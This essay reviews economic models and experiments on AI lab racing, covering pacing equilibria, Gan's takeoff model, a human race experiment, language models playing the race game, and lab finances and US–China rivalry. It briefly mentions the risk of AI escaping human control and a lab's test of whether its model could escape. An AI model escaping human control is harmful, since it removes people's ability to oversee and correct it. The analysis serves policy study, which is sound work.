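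If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same two cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to the firms. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 0.40 and racing only 0.34, so both firms would prefer to pace. But a firm that expects a race will still race, because a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races from the start.

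Both firms can keep each other pacing if each threatens to race for ever once the other stops pacing. The threat is credible when the hazard is between the cutoffs, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that always races. Firms in this position need to trust each other more than they need a regulator. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms would rather race, so competition isn't forcing them to, and a rule would have to slow them against their will. The public might still benefit from such a rule, since the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits.

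A greater hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, unlike in Tan's model, because a leading firm can lower the danger by slowing down. In Tan's model, waiting only lets the rival deploy. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are more patient, since the hazard of a race grows over time. Faster progress on safety helps too, because firms that keep in step with a fast-rising threshold give up little by not racing. But even when safety progresses almost as fast as racing firms advance, a race is not always ruled out.

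Pacing also has to start early enough. If the leader is already far above the threshold, its existing models would remain dangerous for a long time during a pause, and it may prefer to keep racing.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this by letting each firm observe the other's progress only after a lag, L. A firm could then appear to pace while it raced in secret. By the time its rival noticed, the firm would have gained a lead of (1 − g)L. It would keep that lead even if the rival then raced forever, so a longer lag makes cheating more profitable.

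With the same values as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing can last only if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09. When the hazard is at least 1, pacing can hold with any lag, and below 0.5 it cannot hold at all. Openness about unreleased models is therefore most useful in the middle range, where the firms want to pace but cannot be sure that the others are pacing too. Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason to have outside evaluators work inside the labs, for example from METR, which tests frontier models.

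The assumption most likely to fail is that the safety threshold rises on its own and that both firms can see it. In practice, safety research depends partly on how much the labs spend on it, and experts disagree about which models are safe. If one firm places the threshold too high, it will go past the real one while believing that it is pacing, and its rival may take the mistake for cheating.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

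The economist Li Gan modeled the race, with dates and percentages, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs compete during this period. Each divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research.

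Most of the important inputs are assumptions. Gan took three of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the number of labs, the 18 months that the takeoff period lasts at full speed, and the 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. These figures are the group's judgements about one scenario. Gan also assumed that a lab racing at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety.

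A lab that does less capability research takes longer, but not in proportion. In the model, its computing power doubles every six months. Research progress rises only with the square root of the computing power that the lab puts into it, so that part of progress doubles every twelve months. The length of the takeoff period in months, T, then depends on the research share x (in percent) as follows:

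2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At a research share of 50%, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. If the lab halves its share to 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. T is then 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 3.59, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because half the computing power still yields 71% of the progress and the lab soon has more chips. To delay arrival to 69 months, the lab would have to cut its research share to 0.06%.

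Delay makes the takeoff safer in the model because it gives safety knowledge time to build up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab also spends longer with dangerous models in use, but at the parameter values Gan chose, this added risk is smaller than the benefit of the extra safety research.

### The contest and the externality

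How long the labs wait depends on how much safety they want in return for a month of delay. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period, on a scale where 100 points correspond to a 63% chance of catastrophe and 139 points to the assumed 75%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains on the others by hurrying. The only reason to hurry is that profits lose value with each month of delay, a loss Gan puts at 0.25%. The labs together would therefore accept another month of delay whenever it removed at least 0.25 points of hazard.

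For a racing lab, saving a month is worth the same 0.25 points in earlier profits, plus 2.5 points in a better chance of winning the prize, or 2.75 in total. But the lab counts only a third of the damage its speed does, because the other two-thirds falls on its rivals. It will therefore wait another month only if the delay removes at least three times 2.75 points, or about 8.3. The table shows how far apart these standards are. The figures of 37 and 20 months come from the formula, and the rest are Gan's.

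| Case | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, one of them slowing to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 20 for the other two | 57% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
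| Three labs, contest but no externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Three labs, externality but no contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

Gan separated the two causes of racing, the contest for the prize and the externality, by removing one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the damage gives three times as much weight, relative to the damage, to everything it gains by speed, including the prize. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65%, but the range of 39% to 91% is more informative.

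The externality here includes only the profits that the other labs would lose in a catastrophe, and leaves out the lives and savings of everyone else. The common rule in the table is the one that would earn the three labs the most in total. The scenario is so dangerous that even this rule, which ignores harm to anyone outside the labs, would almost stop capability research.

A rule that stretched 18 months to nearly six years would be hard to keep in force. If the rule could delay arrival by only twelve months, the best choice would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

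### What one lab can do, and what openness can do

If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two are free to respond, those two slow from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. That would still be an enormous benefit, but the lab would give up most of its chance of the prize to provide it. Rivals might also not slow down. If the prize were smaller relative to what a lab keeps without winning it, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

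Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also helps less than one might expect. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing labs would raise their capability research to the full remaining 75%, and the risk would be 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers audits but not speed, can lower risk without slowing the race.

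The model's most surprising policy is open source, under which every lab would publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all three labs forward together, so a lab that sped up would bring its own profits forward by only a third as much as before. Because each lab also counts only a third of the damage, the externality would no longer bias its choice. The labs would slow down as much as under a common rule, without anyone forcing them.

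Gan warns that real publication falls short of this ideal. Labs can hold some research back, a lab that publishes a few months late stays ahead for those months, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish. The model also deals mainly with the risk that AI escapes human control. A full account would have to include people who might deliberately use published findings to do harm, since openness could increase their number.

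### How far the numbers depend on the inputs

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research, without using data on real labs. At that strength, a lab a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, which does not seem extreme. The calculation shows only that, if AGI is this dangerous and labs still race this fast, impatience and the externality are too weak to explain the pace, and a prize must be driving them.

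The contest explains less of the gap when the assumed danger is lower. When Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowered it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap fell from 65% to 44%. Below about 12%, the contest explains nothing, because the delay of profits and the externality alone would make labs put more than half their computing power into research. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Taken at face value, these estimates would mean that the race can be explained without the prize, but Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates.

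The model also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes 50% research an equilibrium. If the contest keeps its original strength, the labs race at the 95% limit.

### Mergers, transparency and promises

Gan finds that fewer labs would make the race safer, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's scenario, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, a slightly larger drop than if one of the three almost stopped. The effect depends partly on how much danger each lab adds. If each lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rose with every lab that Gan added, up to five. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so they cannot test the effect of numbers. In the 2013 game, extra teams lower the risk in some cases.

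Neither finding is enough to justify merging the labs. A single company in control of AGI could charge what it liked and might become more powerful than governments. Gan's calculation leaves out prices and politics. Gan suggests competition law should treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, which would address speed without reducing the number of labs.

The models differ more sharply on transparency. The 2013 game and *Information Hazards in AI Races* both include cases in which knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams in the 2013 game choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to punish a rival for speeding up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival, and the prospect of being caught deters them from speeding up. Open source in Gan's model reveals how to build the technology as well as how far a lab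 has got. An evaluator who reported only a lab's level of capability would help Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace themselves but would not remove the contest in Gan's model.

The two models also differ on whether a promise to slow down could last. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period, so a lab that broke a voluntary pledge would gain and face no retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh show that retaliation can be enough to hold labs to a pledge if the hazard is high enough and rivals quickly discover a breach. The case for a compulsory rule is therefore strongest when labs cannot see each other's progress, or when the danger is too low to worry them but still higher than everyone else would accept.

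Telling which of these situations the real labs are in requires knowing the hazard, and none of the models provides it. Gan borrowed a figure, and Fudenberg and Koh left the hazard as a variable that can take any value. Two lab heads who disagreed about the danger could both apply Fudenberg and Koh's model correctly, yet one would conclude that the labs can trust each other to pace and the other that they will race willingly.

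## Experiments with people in a simulated race

The firms in these models calculate their best reply to everything a rival might do. Real people may not, and researchers can test this by paying volunteers to race each other. The experiment closest to the AI race uses a version of the game in *To regulate or not*, by the computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues.

### When unsafe play spreads

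In the game, two teams race to dominate a field of AI. In every round, each team chooses whether to develop safely, at a speed of 1, or to skip paying for precautions and develop unsafely, at a higher speed s. Both teams earn money from their products during the race, and the first to finish also wins a large prize, which tied teams share. A team that develops unsafely in every round has a probability p of losing everything, and one that does so in half the rounds runs half that risk. Han's group simulated a population of teams that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

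In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two safe teams get half the prize each. Two unsafe teams also get half each if nothing goes wrong, but they finish s times sooner, so per round they earn s(1 − p) times as much as the safe pair. Teams are therefore better off if all of them are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads by imitation only at a higher p, because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safe teams earn more on average only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

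With s at 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the danger is above 78%, teams play safe without a safety rule, so adding one changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they end up taking risks even though they would all earn more by playing safe, so a rule would help them. Below 33%, they earn more by taking the risk, and a rule would reduce their earnings. Adding teams widens the middle range and removes the top one, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that takes the risk and wins.

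In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more and the problem can reverse. When the danger is modest, simulated teams may play safe even though they would all earn more by taking risks. *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging them to take those risks. That advice is based only on the racers' earnings, so it could be wrong if the risks also endanger the public.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same game on networks where a few firms compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play was rarer than in the original version at almost every level of danger. But the leading labs all compete with one another, so the original version probably describes them better.

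### Racing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the game into an online experiment, funded by the Future of Life Institute. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

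Participants played in anonymous pairs, each acting as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" at the same time. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

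Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser kept the points from each round, however unsafe their moves had been.

Two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each. If both always played unsafe, they could expect 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and only 7 when it was 90%. In the two riskier groups, both players would have gained by playing safe, but each had a strong temptation to play unsafe while the other played safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize at a 10% risk, and can expect 99 points instead of 59.

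### The danger made little difference

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, 56% of moves in both groups were unsafe. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often each person played unsafe, but it did not.

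The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after the first results came in, and 64% of its moves were unsafe. The difference from the 60% group is small and in the expected direction. It is barely significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049), and not significant in a regression that accounts for the pairing of players and their age, sex and nationality. The groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

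When players reliably copy whatever earns more, the experiment's own evolutionary model predicts a far sharper response to risk than participants showed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gives 99% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted the model to the data by making imitation much weaker and random changes of strategy more frequent. They had also chosen its strategies after seeing how people played, so the fit is weak support for the model.

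The flat response fits poorly with any theory in which racers slow down as the danger grows, including Fudenberg and Koh's. But two pounds may be too little to make people work out the odds.

### How players reacted to each other

After the results did not support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han searched for other patterns in 2,888 moves from the second round on. Such exploratory findings need more caution, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

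The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In the fullest regression, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were 83% higher if the opponent had done so in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, odds ratio 1.83, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would therefore do so about 65% of the time. These figures apply to players who had just played safe themselves and were roughly level with their opponent.

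The type of regression the researchers preregistered gives a weaker result. It allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, and the coefficient falls to 0.282, an odds ratio of 1.33 (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore be a difference between pairs. But pairs may also differ because their members copied each other early on, in which case this regression understates the effect. Copying is also common in repeated games that don't involve a race. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often copy their opponent's last move.

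The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. After both players had played safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of an unsafe move (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). The relationship reverses after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were ahead tended to be more unsafe. A simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position for all situations shows no reliable effect. Position is also hard to separate from habit, since players get ahead by playing unsafe.

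The state of the race and both players' previous moves don't predict individual moves well. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on this information, and its balanced accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also recalculated the original regression and got almost the same coefficients. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but this was not a replication, because they used the same participants' data and both of the original researchers took part.

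### A rival in every game

The experiment's largest gap is that nobody played alone or for a smaller prize, so the results cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. An unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the opponent did, so people might have chosen it even with no race to win. The experiment therefore did not test the central part of the incentive claim.

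The danger in the game also differed from the AI catastrophe people worry about, which could kill everyone, including the losing lab's staff. In the game, the player who came second was safe. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even do better by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always played unsafe, a player who matched every move could expect 7 points, while one who played safe in the first round and then matched the rival would finish half a step behind with about 17. Participants also bore all the risk of their own unsafe moves, unlike the labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

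Other differences could make labs more careful than the volunteers. Executives take longer than two minutes over a decision and answer to regulators and colleagues. They can also talk to each other, which the volunteers could not. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments test monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns. I think the most useful addition would be a group that plays alone for the same money.

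### Older contests in the laboratory

Some earlier experiments did vary the rewards for winning. In their review, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in laboratory tournaments often take more risk when the contest is closer to winner-take-all, when they are unlikely to win, or when a gamble could improve their rank. The first pattern fits the 2013 game's prediction that a larger prize leads to less safety. The effects also depend on the rules, on gender and on whether someone has won or lost before. These tournaments rarely resemble a technology race, in which risky moves both speed up progress and add to a danger that builds over time. The closest precedent Fernández Domingos and Han cite is a repeated patent race published by the economist Daniel Zizzo in 2002.

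*Contests with sequential moves* (2024) found that people also copy each other in contests over money. Three people invested to win a prize, and those who moved later tended to match the earlier investments. Risk aversion lowered investment only for players in some positions, which resembles the weak role of risk preference in the AI race experiment. However, spending more to win is different from risking disaster, and a lab could match a rival's budget without cutting its tests.

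Role-playing games include more of the politics but lack experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act out possible futures of AI development and diplomacy. The paper draws its lessons from interviews with three senior facilitators about the sessions they ran, so the lessons are closer to expert opinion than to measurements of players' behavior.

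### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and the human participants at 56%. Individual people varied across almost the whole range, while most of the models each stayed within a narrow band. Some models responded to the level of risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose the unsafe move almost every time when the maximum risk was lowest and hardly ever when it was highest.

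The instructions could matter even more than the danger. When the researchers described a company's executive as fond of risk instead of cautious, unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models also may not understand the game well. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time.

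Races among three, four and five copies of the same model showed no steady rise in unsafe play as the number of players grew. This is a poor test of the economists' prediction about the number of firms, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate in two standard economic games when play lasted several rounds and both sides could gain, though this too depended on the model and the prompt.

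## Capital, customers and states: what pushes the companies to go faster

The volunteers in the simulated race got £2 for finishing ahead. A lab that builds a better model gets customers and investors, whose money pays for the computing power and staff to build the next one. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure to go faster.

### What a better model earns

OpenAI's sales in autumn 2026 suggest how closely revenue can follow the quality of a model. Sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September, but its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a much cooler reception, and growth stopped. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

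The November figure comes from unnamed insiders and is unaudited. To calculate annualised revenue, OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Other companies project a year's revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). OpenAI's earlier growth was very fast. Its finance chief put annualised revenue at roughly $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025 (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030*, 2026). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, again according to unnamed sources (Financial Express, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, 2026).

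Anthropic had to publish fuller accounts because it was selling shares. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. Quarterly results are normally unaudited, but a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus.

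Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes this mainly to users disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's were impressive. Understanding AI raises another possibility, that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. If so, a better model would bring in less revenue than the labs expect.

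More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That share may overstate how much Anthropic's revenue depends on new models, because existing customers also switch to them, and some might have kept paying for the older ones.

A rival's release can change a lab's plans within weeks. Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could make ChatGPT faster and more reliable. This is good evidence that labs speed up in response to each other, but weak evidence that competition makes them cut back on safety, since the projects OpenAI reportedly paused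 were commercial.

### Investors, and the bills their money will have to cover

OpenAI and Anthropic operate on a similar financial scale. Anthropic's figures in the table come from its filings, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). OpenAI's unaudited figures come from company statements and press reports.

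| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace | About $50 billion a year at the pace of November 2026 |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at its listing price | $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round |
| Cash and similar holdings, end of September | $131.8 billion, before its listing | More than $130 billion |
| Computing commitments | $895 billion up to 2045 (including some other infrastructure), with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030 | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
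| Stock-market listing | November 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. In early December its shares traded 45% above the listing price.

Most of Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting effect. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, the increase counted as a loss. Its operations made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. As thezvi points out, the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion. A shortage of cash therefore can't have hurried Anthropic in 2026.

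Anthropic's commitments of nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030 work out at about $105 billion a year, more than its annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace. Its September cash and the money from the listing and the private sale come to about $237 billion, a little over half of the commitments. Most of the rest has to come from customers Anthropic does not yet have, or from further borrowing and share sales.

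Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion of the commitments it has made since late 2025 whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Safak. Losing customers by slowing down would therefore be more dangerous for the company now than before it signed these contracts. But it could cut back its research and use the chips it rents to serve customers instead of training new models, for as long as demand for its existing models lasted.

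OpenAI's plans have been less stable. It once said it had committed to spending over $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. By February 2026 it was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, as Free Malaysia Today reported, and it has since signed up for about $750 billion. Because announced plans can shrink this much, they are a weaker measure of the pressure on a lab than signed contracts.

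OpenAI also depends more on investors. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation, according to reports that Forlini cites. At $45 billion a year, $130 billion would last just under three years.

Investors dislike talk of slowing down. When the heads of several labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, AI stocks fell. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, calls this reaction a strong incentive to keep going (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). The incentive should affect OpenAI more than Anthropic, because Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, but Yeni Safak reports another possible reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic before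 listing itself.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders have the votes to keep that promise. But Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals (Yeni Safak). That warning is hard to reconcile with Daniela Amodei's view that the market rewards safety, though a prospectus lists even unlikely risks.

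### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). All of them make chips or rent out computing power, and most of Anthropic's committed spending will go on these. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft.

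When a supplier invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on the supplier's products, the supplier's sales rise even though nobody outside the circle has bought anything. This speeds up the loop because the lab gets its chips before its customers have paid for them. It also makes the companies financially dependent on one another. If AI earns less than they expect, share prices could fall, debts could become harder to repay and promised revenue could not arrive. Yeni Safak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of this kind.

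A chip maker that sells to several labs gains when they all go faster, whichever lab wins. Nvidia and the cloud provider Oracle both rely on OpenAI as a major customer. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12% on the day the press reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. These suppliers clearly have an interest in growth, but this doesn't show that any of them has asked a lab to shorten its safety tests.

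Anthropic even rents computing power from a direct competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Musk therefore earns money when Anthropic does well, which would make the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' game. But the contract also gives Anthropic access to chips it might not have found elsewhere. Financial Express reports that Anthropic told investors it competes for computing power with much richer companies, many of which own data centres or have their own chips made.

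### Researchers, and AI that does research

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its listing price valued the company at roughly $280 million per employee. A rival could therefore pay a great deal for a few people who know how to build the best models and still consider it a bargain. Researchers also tend to want the newest models and plenty of computing power. A lab that deliberately fell behind would risk losing some of them, and much of what they know, to the lab that overtook it.

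Employees' shares add to this pressure because they tie much of the staff's wealth to the company's success. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News. Most shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately. The shares will do less to keep people at the company once the restriction ends in 2027.

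People also leave labs that they think are moving too fast. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Labs may therefore lose staff who can afford to leave if they move too fast, as well as if they move too slowly. To tell which effect is larger, we would need a record of where departing researchers went and how fast their new employers were moving, rather than a few well-known resignations.

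AI now does some of the research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". As AI takes over more of this work, a better model helps build its successor directly, even before customers or investors pay for more staff. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to automate this work fully, so that AI improves itself, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that believes this has a commercial reason to automate its research even if its leaders think doing so is dangerous.

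### How long a lead lasts

The research institute Epoch AI ranks models on an index of their capabilities. In its 2026 table, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and leaders kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

On its face, this counts against a winner-takes-all prize. The runner-up usually gets another chance within a few months, and customers can switch. Competition has also driven prices down. OpenAI cut some prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. According to Morningstar data quoted by Yeni Safak, the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024.

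Yet customers still pay much more for the best models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Being near the front seems to bring a lab a sizeable reward, but the lab has to stay there to keep it.

A delay also takes up a larger share of a short lead. Suppose a lab's new model will be the best on the market until a rival's release in seven weeks. If the lab spends four of those weeks on more testing, it loses 57% of its time in the lead. If the rival's release were two years away, the lab would lose only 4%. Labs could therefore skimp on tests even if none expected to win outright.

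In Armstrong and colleagues' game, safety depends on the size of the lead and on how much worse off the loser is. Epoch's table shows that leads are short, which makes the race more dangerous. But it contains little about how well the runner-up does, so it is not enough to determine how much safety the labs would give up.

A record of past leads also cannot rule out a decisive prize in the future. Suppose two labs follow the same path, with the second always four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's model is 26% more capable than the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same four-month gap makes the leader's model four times as capable. The leader might then be able to take most of the market or attack its rival's computers. But a model that scores four times as high on a capability index may not be four times as powerful in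 the world, and the follower could still catch up by copying.

### The argument from China

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (both remarks reported by Curi and colleagues). He was assuming that Chinese labs would keep going at full speed whatever American labs did, and that coming second would be a disaster.

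Chinese labs are close competitors. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Epoch's four-month gap is only a rough guide to China's position, because some open models are American and Alibaba keeps its most powerful model closed. If Chinese labs learn from American models, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese progress.

It is harder to say whether Chinese labs are racing to AGI in particular. Liang Wenfeng has said in interviews that AGI is DeepSeek's goal. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, has called for international cooperation on AI that improves itself, so he evidently takes the possibility seriously. But the Chinese government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. The plan is only weak evidence about the labs' goals, because a government can promote the use of AI while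 some of its companies pursue AGI.

Judging by funding, the effort appears smaller, at least at DeepSeek. In late 2026 it was close to raising $12 billion, about a ninth of what Anthropic raised from its listing and private sale. But Alibaba and Tencent can pay for their own research, and a lab that follows others may need less money to keep up.

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how Chinese labs have recently become more open about safety. Tencent published independent tests of its Hy4 model for the most serious risks, and DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced its latest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before this, safety reports had been rare. An analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026 found that developers had published one for only 3.6%.

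Thorbecke thinks that such work weakens the American argument, and that China's government has its own reasons to fear machines it cannot control. Her second point seems stronger to me. Publishing a safety report is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than months of delay, so it doesn't show that the lab would slow down if American labs did. Bessent's claim that China would not slow down is equally unproven, since American labs have not slowed down for long enough to test it.

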